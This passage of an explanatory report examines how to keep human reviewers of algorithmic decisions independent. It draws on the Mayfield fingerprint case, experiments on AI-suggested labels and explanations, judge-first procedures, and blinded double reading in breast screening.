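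The inquiry found much clearer evidence of bias in the first examiner's work. Before the search, he had marked seven features of the crime-scene print for the computer. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of them, and each change made the crime-scene print look more like Mayfield's. Daoud's print later showed that the examiner had been right the first time about four of the five. He also charted five more similar features that had no counterpart in Daoud's print. The inquiry called this "circular reasoning", because he had used Mayfield's print to decide what the crime-scene print contained and then treated the resemblance as evidence. The investigators could establish that he had done this only because the computer search had preserved a partial record of what he saw before he had a suspect.

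### Linear sequential unmasking

The FBI responded by changing the order of the work. By 2011, its examiners had to finish and document their analysis of a mark before looking at any known print, according to DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). This is the core of *linear sequential unmasking*, a forensic method that controls the order in which an examiner receives information. With the later additions that make up its expanded version, it works as follows:

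1. Whoever prepares the file removes information that has no bearing on the task.
2. The examiner studies the trace, meaning the material in question, such as a mark from a crime scene, and records its features.
3. The examiner receives the reference material, such as a suspect's fingerprints, and compares the two.
4. The examiner may revise the first analysis, but only within limits, and documents every change.
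5. The examiner receives any other relevant information in a planned order and documents its effect in the same way.

The Mayfield case also shows why the first step is needed. When the examiners first identified Mayfield, they didn't know that he was a Muslim or that he had represented a convicted terrorist. They later learned both facts, which were irrelevant to comparing fingerprints, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that this knowledge probably contributed to their failure to reconsider when the Spanish police raised doubts.

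The fourth step restricts changes to the analysis but doesn't ban them, because reference material can legitimately help an examiner notice a faint feature and correct a mistake. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes the method as allowing limited changes after the examiner has seen the reference material, with a record of each. A supervisor can then see whether the examiner altered the analysis to fit the suspect.

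For the fifth step, *Evaluating the validity of testimony* recommends putting information earlier if it is less biasing, more objective and more relevant. A forensic pathologist, for example, should examine the body before anything else. *Biased and Biasing* applies the same idea to a detective, who should watch camera footage before reading eyewitness statements. The criteria can conflict. An anonymous tip that the woman's flat is empty is relevant to her claim, but it is subjective and very biasing, so it should probably come after the meter readings and the hospital letter.

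Experimental evidence supports the second step, examining the trace alone. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked examiners whether fingerprint traces were good enough to compare. Examiners were more likely to say yes when they saw a non-matching print beside the trace, even if the trace was highly unsuitable. The experiment didn't test whether the full sequence leads to fewer wrong decisions.

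An algorithm's finding is usually the most biasing item in a review of its decisions and often the least direct evidence, so the reviewer should see it last. The rest of the method needs some adaptation because a benefit file has no single trace. In the woman's case, a sensible order would be the entitlement rules and her application, then the hospital letter and meter readings, then the tip, and finally the score with its rationale.

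### Labels suggested by a language model

Language models make it easy to frame every case for the reviewer with a label, a rationale and a summary, and all three may read as if a competent colleague wrote them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much suggested labels influence the people who review them.

The experiment involved 410 online workers. In the main part, the workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination, choosing from 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people judged each excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw labels from GPT-4 listed under the text, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or the same labels already highlighted among the answer options.

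Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, that share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the labels appeared. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted, the largest increase. A designer who preselects the model's answer should expect a similar effect on reviewers.

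The workers were still paying attention when they had GPT-4's suggestions, and failed simple comprehension checks about as often as they did without them. The assisted groups averaged between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds without help, although they also had to rate the suggestions. They felt more confident in their answers too.

The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Workers on their own applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19. A health department that relied on the second set would have a different picture of why people got vaccinated.

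Reviewed labels can also make the model look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model applies wrong labels or misses correct ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, even though its output was the same. An agency that treats its reviewers' confirmations as the truth will overstate its model's accuracy in the same way.

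The second score is not valid, because people who had seen GPT-4's answers could no longer provide an independent standard for judging them. This is true even though some of the movement may not have been error. The task was subjective, the unassisted workers often disagreed with each other, and GPT-4's suggestions may have reminded people of labels they had overlooked. The workers were also not specialists, and newer models may make better suggestions.

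### Summaries written by a model

A case summary is riskier than a label because it can combine most of the other channels of influence. The model selects, orders and words the facts. "The claimant has not explained her absence" and "The file contains a hospital discharge letter dated 12 May" could both come from summaries of the same case, and neither states a verdict. Telling the model to leave out its conclusion would therefore not make the summary neutral.

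For a short file, an index is safer than a summary. It can list each document's date, author, type and length, so the reviewer can find what she needs without being given an interpretation of it. For a file of 600 pages, an index won't be enough. The agency could instead use a fixed template that has the same factual questions for every case and links each answer to a page, and it could withhold the model's finding from the system that fills in the template. The reviewer should still read the main documents herself, because the links only let her check the answers and she could miss facts that the summary leaves out.

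Using a second model to write the summary may help less than hoped. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama, another language model, agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted people (0.47 and 0.44). Those figures are for labels rather than summaries, but they suggest that two models can interpret a text in a similar way that people don't share.

### Whether explanations help

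Green warned that showing the reviewer the model's reasons can increase her trust in a wrong output, even when the aim is to help her find flaws in them. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* when people worked with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not these were correct.

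One likely reason is that an explanation looks like additional evidence, although it only restates the basis of the finding. The sentence "ten weeks of almost no electricity use suggest an empty flat" adds no evidence beyond the meter readings, but it gives the reviewer a plausible story. She may then check only whether the story makes sense, and not ask what else could have produced the same readings.

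The best opposing evidence comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues. In five experiments, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and they also overrelied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them more money.

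The EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, also favours explanations. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that systems give operators confidence scores and a clear rationale, but warns that a system's outputs can frame the available choices and nudge people towards particular conclusions.

These positions are easier to reconcile if one asks what checking the explanation would reveal. A person can follow a proposed path through a maze and see whether it hits a wall. In the woman's case, the reviewer can check the rationale against the meter and still miss the mistake, because what the rationale says about the electricity is true and the mistake lies in what it omits. An explanation is therefore most useful when the reviewer can test it quickly and the test would expose the error. Even then, the reviewer loses very little by recording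 her own view before reading it.

### A fraud file before and after redaction

The table shows how an agency might rebuild the woman's file for the reviewer's first look.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Queue name | Suspected fraud, high priority | Housing support reviews |
| Score | 87 out of 100, in red | Hidden until she records a judgement |
| Label | Probable non-residence | Was the claimant entitled to support for this flat between 3 March and 12 May? |
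| Rationale | Ten weeks of almost no electricity use suggest an empty flat | Hidden at first; the entitlement rules appear in its place, including the rule on hospital stays |
| Meter readings | A chart with the ten weeks shaded | Twelve months of readings, unshaded |
| Documents | Sorted by relevance to the suspected fraud, with the hospital letter last | Sorted in the same order for every case of this type |
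| Summary | Claimant appears to have left the property and has given no explanation | An index with the date, author, type and length of each document |
| Earlier flags | Flagged in January, no action taken | Hidden until she records a judgement |
| Name and nationality | Shown at the top | A case number, unless identity is in question |
| Decision buttons | "Confirm" already selected | Continue payments, stop payments or request more information, with none selected |

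Several of these changes are easy to miss. An earlier flag is also a finding, so showing it would reveal the model's previous result. The name and nationality don't come from the model, but they are removed because they have no bearing on where the woman lived and could prejudice a reviewer. The queue name needs to change because it would otherwise reveal the answer before the reviewer opened the file.

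The redesigned file takes longer to read because the reviewer has to work through twelve months of readings instead of one shaded chart, and find the hospital letter through the index. The agency can save some of that time by leaving out documents irrelevant to the question, provided that a person sets the rule for leaving them out and applies it to all cases of the same type.

Redaction can also remove too much. If the agency removed the meter readings because the model had relied on them, the reviewer would lose evidence about whether anyone lived in the flat. Whether to redact a field depends on whether it describes the case or the model's assessment of it. Some fields describe both and need to be rewritten to leave out the assessment.

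### Evidence that the model has already chosen

Hiding the verdict doesn't remove the model's influence if the model also chose the evidence. As the EDPS notes, decision-support systems typically determine which data are relevant before they produce an output. Suppose the agency's software searches the woman's records and attaches the eight documents it ranks as most relevant to non-residence, including the meter readings but not the hospital letter. A reviewer who never sees the score could read all eight documents carefully and still stop the payments. The reviewer's agreement would look like independent confirmation, which might make the error harder to correct than if she had simply clicked "confirm".

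The remedy is to have people who know the entitlement rules choose the documents instead of the model. They can draw up a list for each type of case. For suspected non-residence, the list should include anything that could explain a permitted absence. The reviewer should also be able to search the woman's full record, and the agency should ask her for her account, since some explanations won't be in any database.

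The way this case reached a reviewer also made a mistake more likely. The FBI's system searched the prints of tens of millions of people for those most like the mark from Madrid. If the database doesn't include the person who left the mark, such a search will find the people whose prints are hardest to tell apart from his. If one person in ten million had a print close enough to mislead an examiner, a search of 50 million people would find about five of them, but a suspect whom detectives found by other means would be very unlikely to be one. A member of the international panel told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one had involved candidates from computer searches.

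A fraud model selects cases in a similar way. Among honest claimants, it picks out those whose records look most like fraud, so even a perfectly redacted file may contain misleading evidence. Dror and Wertheim suggest that fingerprint examiners may need a stricter standard of similarity when a candidate comes from a large database. The benefit reviewer could likewise require more than the pattern that triggered the flag, such as evidence that the woman was living somewhere else.

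## Recording the reviewer's judgement before revealing the algorithm's

A redacted file usually hides the score from the reviewer only temporarily, because the model's output may reflect something she missed, and under some rules she is expected to understand it. The agency can still control when she sees the score. If the software stores her first judgement before revealing the score, the agency has a record of her judgement that the score could not have influenced.

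### The procedure

1. The reviewer opens the redacted file and reads the main documents.
2. She chooses a verdict from the options that would actually settle the case, such as continuing the payments, stopping them or asking for more information.
3. She records how confident she is and writes a short reason that names the document she relied on.
4. The software locks this entry and stamps it with the time.
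5. The software reveals the finding, together with its rationale and any earlier flags.
6. If the finding changes her mind, she makes a second entry with its own reason, and the software keeps both.

For the woman who spent ten weeks in hospital, the reviewer's first entry might be "Continue payments, 90% confident. The discharge letter covers the whole period, and the rules allow hospital stays." The screen then shows the algorithm's score of 87 and the sentence about electricity use. The reviewer already knows why nobody was using electricity, and so learns nothing new from that sentence.

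She should record her confidence before the reveal because doubt tends to disappear once people see an answer. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgement 35% of the time on their own and 1% of the time with AI advice. When they could earn money for accuracy, the figures were 39% and 7%. A reviewer who would have asked for more information on her own may not think to ask after seeing an 87.

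The reviewer also has to record a reason before the reveal, since a reason written afterwards may only justify agreeing with the model. But it is probably not worth requiring a long explanation. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them. Those given no help followed its steering 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who were warned at the moment of manipulation. Those who also had to write a reply to the warning followed it 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. Each group had only 30 people, and replying to a warning is a different task from justifying a verdict, but the result is still a reason to doubt that more writing means more thought. One sentence that names a document is enough for someone else to check the reason.

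The lock preserves a full record of what she thought before the reveal. Investigators in the Mayfield case had only a partial one.

After the reviewer's first entry is locked, she should still be able to make a second, because the algorithm's rationale may point to a page she overlooked. Choosing which entry decides the case is harder, and depends on whether reviewers who judged correctly change their minds when they see a wrong finding from the algorithm.

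### What wrong advice does to a good first judgement

Agudo and colleagues tested this in two online experiments. In the first, 150 participants from Spain judged three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, either all suggesting guilt or all suggesting innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

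Everyone answered twice in each case. They rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low without the AI's rating on the screen, and they either confirmed or changed the AI's rating when they could see it. The groups differed only in the order of these answers, with 74 people judging first and 76 seeing the AI's rating first.

| Share of participants who answered correctly | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
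|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, AI's rating off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Wrong advice, AI's rating on the screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Right advice, AI's rating off the screen (both cases correct) | 35.1% | 63.2% |

In the case where the AI's advice was wrong, people who judged first were far more likely to be right than people who had already seen its rating. Most of that advantage disappeared once they saw the rating too. The remaining gap, 43.2% correct against 34.2%, was not statistically significant.

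Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 gave the AI's answer with the rating on the screen, while 32 gave the right answer and 32 chose "medium". Those who chose "medium" seem to have taken the advice as a reason for doubt and settled on a compromise, which is closer to anchoring than to automation bias.

Seeing the AI's rating first helped people when the rating was right. Of the people who saw it first, 63.2% got both of those cases correct, compared with 35.1% of those who judged without it. The second figure is low partly because it counts only people who were right twice. If success in one case was independent of success in the other, 35.1% on both means about 59% on each, close to the 66.2% that people achieved alone in the third case. On the same assumption, people who saw the rating first were right about 80% of the time when it was correct, and 36.8% of the time when it was wrong.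 The early rating therefore helped people when it was correct and harmed them when it was wrong, while people who judged first did about equally well in every case.

Experiment 2 had 260 Spanish-speaking participants, mostly from Mexico and Spain, and nine cases, three of them with wrong AI advice. The researchers also replaced the three-point scale for people's own judgements with a 0–100 scale, and used only witness statements that pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. When the AI's rating contradicted the statements, people who judged before seeing it stayed closer to the evidence. When the statements suggested innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average, compared with 28.2 for people who had already seen the rating. When the statements suggested guilt and the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8 respectively.

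This time the order made no significant difference in the six cases with right advice, so judging first may do less harm than experiment 1 suggested. But the protection against wrong advice again did not last. When the wrong advice was on the screen, 31.3% of the people who had judged first answered all three cases with wrong advice correctly, compared with 29.5% of the others.

The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, so the numbers may not carry over to trained staff. But the researchers deliberately made the cases easy, and a wrong finding could sway a reviewer more when the evidence in a real file is ambiguous.

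These results support locking the reviewer's first judgement so that she cannot change it. If an agency lets her revise it after seeing the algorithm's finding, and then acts on the revised answer, it exposes a good judgement to the influence it was trying to avoid. The locked judgement should therefore count as her verdict. If it disagrees with the algorithm's finding, someone else should settle the case. Agudo and colleagues likewise recommend that the human judge first, the AI provide a second opinion and a third party make the final decision.

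The reviewer's second entry is still useful because it records any change of mind. Suppose she first decided to stop the payments, then read the rationale and realised that the model had no information about hospital stays. Her locked first entry agrees with the model's finding, but her doubts are a good reason not to act on it yet. If she changes her mind in either direction, the case should therefore go to somebody else.

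### Radiologists who judged first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tried both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible abnormalities was present. Eleven saw an AI tool's output alongside the image. The other eight recorded provisional diagnoses before revealing the output, and could then revise them.

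The radiologists who judged first agreed less with the AI, whether or not it was right. When the AI flagged an abnormality, they marked it as present 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the radiologists who saw the output from the start. For abnormalities on which the researchers expected experts to agree, the radiologists who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. These gaps are small and few radiologists took part, but the differences are in the same directions as those in Agudo's first experiment.

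Comparing abnormalities that the AI rated just below and just above 60% gives a better idea of how it influenced the radiologists, because the display put a red triangle beside any rated at 60% or higher. The radiologists who saw the output from the start identified 20% of the abnormalities just below 60% and 48% of those just above it, a rise of 28 percentage points. For the radiologists who judged first, the shares were 25% and 40%, a rise of 15 points. They hardly ever revised their diagnoses, so their rise probably reflects the X-rays themselves. The 13-point difference between the two rises is a rough estimate of the triangle's effect.

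Most of the difference came from abnormalities that were not critical to the animal's health. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists who saw its output first agreed with it in 76% of their diagnoses, compared with 65% for those who judged first. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the critical abnormalities and paid less attention to the flags. If so, the order would probably matter most in cases an agency's reviewers regard as routine.

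Judging first did not measurably lengthen the task. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though the fastest radiologist took just over a minute and the slowest took over six. With so much variation among 19 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest delay.

Both groups said they would want a colleague's opinion on about 1% of their diagnoses, but in different circumstances. When a radiologist had marked an abnormality that the AI had not flagged, those who judged first wanted a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who saw the AI's output first. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 9% and 22%. Those who judged first seem to have been less troubled by the AI's disagreement because they had already committed themselves. Reviewers may therefore see no need to ask for a second opinion, which is a good reason to send disagreements to another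 person automatically.

### When the order makes little difference

Other experiments have had mixed results, which seem to depend largely on how good the AI was and what the researchers measured. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), described by Agudo and colleagues, participants estimated the chance that defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's and then gave a final answer. They did better than those who saw the algorithm's estimate first and those who never saw it. Fogliato and colleagues call the gain marginal, and an earlier experiment by Fogliato with a similar set-up found no effect of order.

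The randomised trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* found, if anything, an advantage for clinicians seeing the AI's opinion first. Clinicians scored 85% on diagnostic cases when the AI gave its opinion before they did, 82% when it gave it afterwards and 75% without the AI. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

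The AI alone scored 87% in that trial, so a clinician who deferred to it would usually have scored higher. An organisation that mainly wants answers that are good on average, and has a strong model, may reasonably show reviewers the model's output early, but the benefit agency needs its reviewer to catch the model's mistakes.

The order also matters for model-written text. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants rated products after reading an AI summary and a set of user reviews. The summary influenced their ratings more when they read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. This supports giving the reviewer the source documents first, so that she forms her view from the evidence before reading any summary.

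If seeing the algorithm's answer first changes reviewers' judgements, anchoring is not necessarily the cause. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins points out that people may be deferring to the AI unless they see a clear reason not to. In one experiment he discusses, the researchers told workers that the AI was 85% accurate, when its accuracy on the main task was only around 60%. Workers who believed this had a sensible reason to follow the AI. Having reviewers record their judgement first guards against both anchoring and deference, because they have not yet seen the algorithm's answer. After the reveal, though, it would help to tell them the model's actual error rate in similar cases.

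The best arrangement may also vary with the task. Kokje et al. (2026) studied people who received AI advice when comparing faces and concluded that no single way of presenting the advice suits every use.

### Cognitive forcing and how people rate it

Researchers classify making a judgement before seeing the algorithm's as a form of *cognitive forcing*, which is any step that interrupts a quick, intuitive response and makes a person think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses to consider another diagnosis. Designers of AI tools can also make people ask for the advice or wait for it to load.

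Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing by asking participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants who decided before seeing wrong AI advice performed better and followed it less often than those who saw it straight away. No group avoided overreliance completely.

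People tend to dislike cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises earlier work in which participants found the most effective designs frustrating and complex. The veterinary radiologists reacted similarly. Those who judged first found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% for the others. They also gave it a lower average rating for making them faster (2.5 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale), although both groups took about the same time. Some of this dissatisfaction is reasonable, because advice that arrives after somebody has finished the work can only confirm the answer or reopen the case.

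An agency that judges the procedure by staff satisfaction may therefore drop it because of the feature that makes it work. The agency could explain to reviewers that the algorithm's finding appears at the end to provide a check on the case rather than to save them time.

People affected by a decision may object less to the use of an algorithm if the reviewer judges the case first. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports two experiments in which participants read about invented medical consultations. Their aversion to a doctor's use of diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor had assessed the case independently before seeing the AI's output. Their willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed less.

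### Clinging to the first answer

Recording a judgement first can also make a reviewer too attached to it. The veterinary radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's output. They changed just 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the output, and often spent little time looking at it. They missed a chance to be more accurate, because the AI was right about 94% of the abnormalities and they were right about 90%.

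*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency across ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When the AI disagreed with people, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

That 80% seems hard to reconcile with Agudo's study, in which many participants abandoned a correct judgement. The kinds of answer people could give may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues analysed choices between two options, where changing one's mind means reversing the decision. Agudo's participants could move to "medium", and the pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues could adjust a percentage. People may be more willing to adjust an estimate than to reverse a decision, so the first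 entry should be a real decision about the payments. A reviewer who moves from "continue payments" to "request more information" after seeing the score may have done the same as Agudo's participants who moved to "medium", so the log should count it as a change.

Psychologists explain in several ways why people cling to their first judgement. People dislike discarding work they have already done, and they look for evidence that supports what they have said. Fogliato and colleagues also cite research in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even though reversing had improved the outcome.

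It might seem that the agency should press reviewers to reconsider, since the model is usually right. The earlier example of 1,000 flags shows the danger. An independent reviewer correctly overrides 80 of the 100 false flags. Suppose that she also wrongly overrides 90 of the 900 correct ones. She then sees every finding and may revise, and she responds as people did in the ten datasets:

- She gives up 20% of her 80 correct overrides, so 16 more false flags stand.
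- She gives up 34% of her 90 mistaken overrides, so she puts about 31 correct flags back.

Her accuracy rises from 89% to about 90.5%, because she corrects more mistakes than she makes. But the number of false flags that stand rises from 20 to 36. An agency that looked only at accuracy would conclude that letting her revise had improved the review, even though almost twice as many honest claimants lost their payments. The rates come from other tasks and may be different for benefit staff. The conflict arises whenever correct flags greatly outnumber false ones, because a small share of the correct flags can then amount to more cases than a large share of the false ones.

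If a reviewer clings to her first answer, it is better to keep that answer and ask somebody else to settle the disagreement. Berger and colleagues used the ten datasets to calculate how this would have worked. One person's unaided answer stood if it matched the AI's, and otherwise a second person's unaided answer decided. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than letting people revise their answers after seeing the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. However, it was about 12 points less accurate in the cases where the AI was wrong, because the second person often got those cases wrong too. A simple tiebreak is therefore not enough for a review meant to catch false flags, and much depends on who settles the disagreement and what they know.

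### How the procedure decays

The most likely failure is a *placeholder verdict*. The reviewer has to enter a judgement before the software will show her the score, so she picks an option, types a few words and makes her real decision after seeing the score. The log then shows a blind first judgement that she never made. She has much less reason to do this if the locked first entry, rather than the later one, counts as her verdict, because a careless placeholder could then decide the case.

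Default values encourage the same behaviour. The veterinary radiologists had to estimate the likelihood of each abnormality on a slider that started at 0%, and about three-quarters of their estimates stayed there. Many of the abnormalities were certainly absent, so 0% was often a sensible answer, but Fogliato and colleagues could not tell deliberate answers of 0% from untouched sliders. The confidence field should therefore start empty, like the decision buttons.

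Unequal effort can distort the first entry as well. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants extracted greenhouse gas figures from company reports with the help of AI suggestions, and corrected the AI less often when a correction took extra work. If the form asks for a written reason only when the reviewer continues the payments, a tired reviewer will find it easier to stop them. The form should therefore require the same fields for every verdict.

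Over time, the model's findings can also become visible to reviewers again. A new version of the software adds a coloured icon to the case list, or an automatic email mentions the score. A colleague who has seen the score asks about "that 87". A reviewer may reopen a case she closed last week and find the result still on the screen. After every software update, somebody should go through the whole process as a reviewer would, from the first notification to the locked entry. This won't help if the agency sends only flagged cases to review, because the reviewer then knows the model's conclusion before she opens the file. The agency can still hide the score and rationale, but to hide the verdict it has to change which cases go into the queue.

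Written reasons can also become routine. Reviewers who handle dozens of similar cases a day will keep a few sentences that nobody has questioned and paste them into the form. "Evidence reviewed, absence not explained" would fit almost any file, including the woman's. A supervisor can look for identical wording across cases, although honest reviewers also repeat themselves when cases are alike. Asking reviewers to cite a document and its date makes a copied reason harder to use, since the details will be wrong for the next claimant. The agency should also block AI writing assistants in this field of the form. If a language model drafts the reason from the file, the entry records the evidence the model selected, and the reviewer has again seen a machine's answer before giving her own.

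## Settling disagreements between the reviewer and the algorithm

When the reviewer's locked judgement differs from the algorithm's finding, somebody has to decide which one the agency acts on. In the case of the woman who was in hospital, the reviewer has entered "continue payments", but the model's score of 87 favours stopping them. The agency should set a rule for such cases in advance, because staff who have to improvise will probably choose whichever option closes the file soonest.

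### Four rules for a disagreement

The simplest rule is that the reviewer prevails. Another is that the more cautious outcome prevails. The agency decides which mistake is worse, and takes the action that risks that mistake only if both judgements support it. The reviewer can also reconsider the case after seeing the algorithm's result, or the agency can send the case to an *adjudicator*, a third party who decides.

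Suppose the agency regards stopping an honest claimant's money as the worse mistake. It could let the reviewer's decision stand whenever she disagrees with the model, or it could choose the more cautious option, which here is to continue the payments. For flagged claims, the two rules give the same result. The model's finding always favours stopping the payments, so a reviewer who disagrees must want to continue them, and both rules let her. The rules differ only if the agency also reviews claims that the model didn't flag. If a reviewer suspected fraud in one of those, she could stop the payments under the first rule but not under the second.

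Conferring works between two people, who can show each other what they missed. A model can't do this, so a reviewer who "confers" with one is reconsidering alone with its output on the screen. In the earlier example of 1,000 flags, this nearly doubled the number of false flags upheld.

The same example gives a rough comparison of the rules. The disputed cases are the reviewer's 170 overrides, of which 80 were correct and 90 were mistaken. The table assumes an adjudicator who is exactly as good as the reviewer and whose mistakes are unrelated to hers.

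| Rule | False flags that stand | Correct flags dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer prevails, or caution does | 20 | 90 |
| Reviewer reconsiders after seeing the finding | 36 | 59 |
| Adjudicator decides | 36 | 9 |

The adjudicator restores most of the correct flags but sides with the model against 16 honest claimants whom the reviewer would have protected. In practice, the same files tend to mislead both the reviewer and the adjudicator, so the adjudicator would side with the model against fewer honest claimants but also restore fewer of the correct flags.

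New evidence helps more than another opinion on the same file. If phoning the hospital cuts the share of disputed false flags that the adjudicator misses from 20% to 5%, the total number of false flags left in place falls from 36 to 24. An agency that cares most about honest claimants should also tell her to continue the payments when she can't decide.

The remaining 20 false flags never reach the person who settles disagreements, because the reviewer wrongly agrees with the model about them. A reviewer who copies the model therefore misses the error and also keeps the case from someone who might have caught it.

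### Blinded and unblinded double reading

Breast screening offers the best evidence on this problem. In England, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides, in a step that screening staff call arbitration. At some centres the second reader can see the first reader's decision, and at others the software shows only the word "Entered" in its place.

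*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded second reading in the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English centres. The second reader was blinded to the first reader's decision for about a third of the women. Among women attending for the first time, unblinded second readers recalled 74.7% of those the first reader had recalled, while blinded second readers recalled 69.8%. Both groups recalled 2.3% of those the first reader had not.

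That last figure makes copying a likely explanation. If the blinded readers had been more reluctant to recall anyone, they should also have recalled fewer of the women the first reader had cleared.

When the second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, the case usually skips arbitration, although some centres also arbitrate recalls that both readers agree on. Across all the women, second readers disagreed with 38.6% of the first reader's recalls when blinded and 33.0% when not. Unblinded second readers saw 39,407 of the first reader's recalls, so the difference is about 2,200 women whose cases might have gone to arbitration if the second reader had been blinded.

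Blinding was also associated with fewer recalls after arbitration. For 60-year-old women at their first screening, the odds ratio was 0.923 (95% credible interval 0.864 to 0.986), where a ratio below 1 means recall was less likely with blinding. For women of average age who had attended before, it was 0.869. Cancer detection did not clearly differ (odds ratio 1.029, interval 0.970 to 1.089). Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader was blinded and 20.6% when not. The blinded centres therefore seem to have spared some healthy women further tests without finding fewer cancers.

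It is less certain that blinding caused this. The first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%). Centres that blind their readers may have better readers or different patients, but the odds ratio for recall was similar (0.883) in the six centres that used both practices, which is some evidence against that explanation.

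Seniority affects how much people copy. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) covers 83,265 sets of mammograms from a Scottish service where the second reader starts without seeing the first reader's opinion but may look at it. Pairs agreed more when the first reader was the more experienced. Agreement had no measurable link with recall or cancer detection, though the figures for many pairs were noisy. If benefit staff think of the model as an expert, they may defer to it as a junior reader defers to a senior one.

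### When one recall is enough

The Dutch screening programme has used the cautious rule, under which a person is recalled if either reader recommends it. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 screenings, each examined by two blinded readers without arbitration.

| | Recalls | Cancers | False recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
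| First reader | 2,928 | 616 | 2,312 |
| Added by the second reader | 612 | 82 | 530 |

The first reader's recalls included just under four false ones for every cancer, and the second reader's additional recalls included between six and seven. The extra false recalls may well be worth accepting to avoid missing a cancer, and Coolen and colleagues favour blinded double reading for this reason. But the additional invasive cancers were more often low-grade, and some might never have harmed the patient.

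Blinding can raise or lower the recall rate, depending on how disagreements are settled. Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier Dutch comparison without arbitration, in which blinding raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3% and sensitivity from 75.5% to 83.1%. Independent readers disagree more often. If one reader's decision is enough for a recall, every extra disagreement becomes a recall, whereas arbitrators can dismiss weak recalls.

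A benefit agency that introduces blind first judgements should expect its reviewers to override the algorithm more often. If the reviewer has the final say, all the additional overrides take effect, including mistaken ones that let fraudulent claims continue. An adjudicator can separate the correct overrides from the mistaken ones, but more overrides mean more work for the adjudicator.

### AI as the second reader

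Several research teams have tested replacing the second human reader with AI. If the first reader doesn't see the AI's output, the two judgements are independent, and any bias for or against the AI enters at arbitration.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) simulated this arrangement using past screenings of 115,973 women at five British services. The number of human readings before arbitration fell by 46.4%, but arbitration readings rose by 60.3%. The simulation couldn't show how arbitrators would treat the AI's opinions, so a companion study asked real arbitrators.

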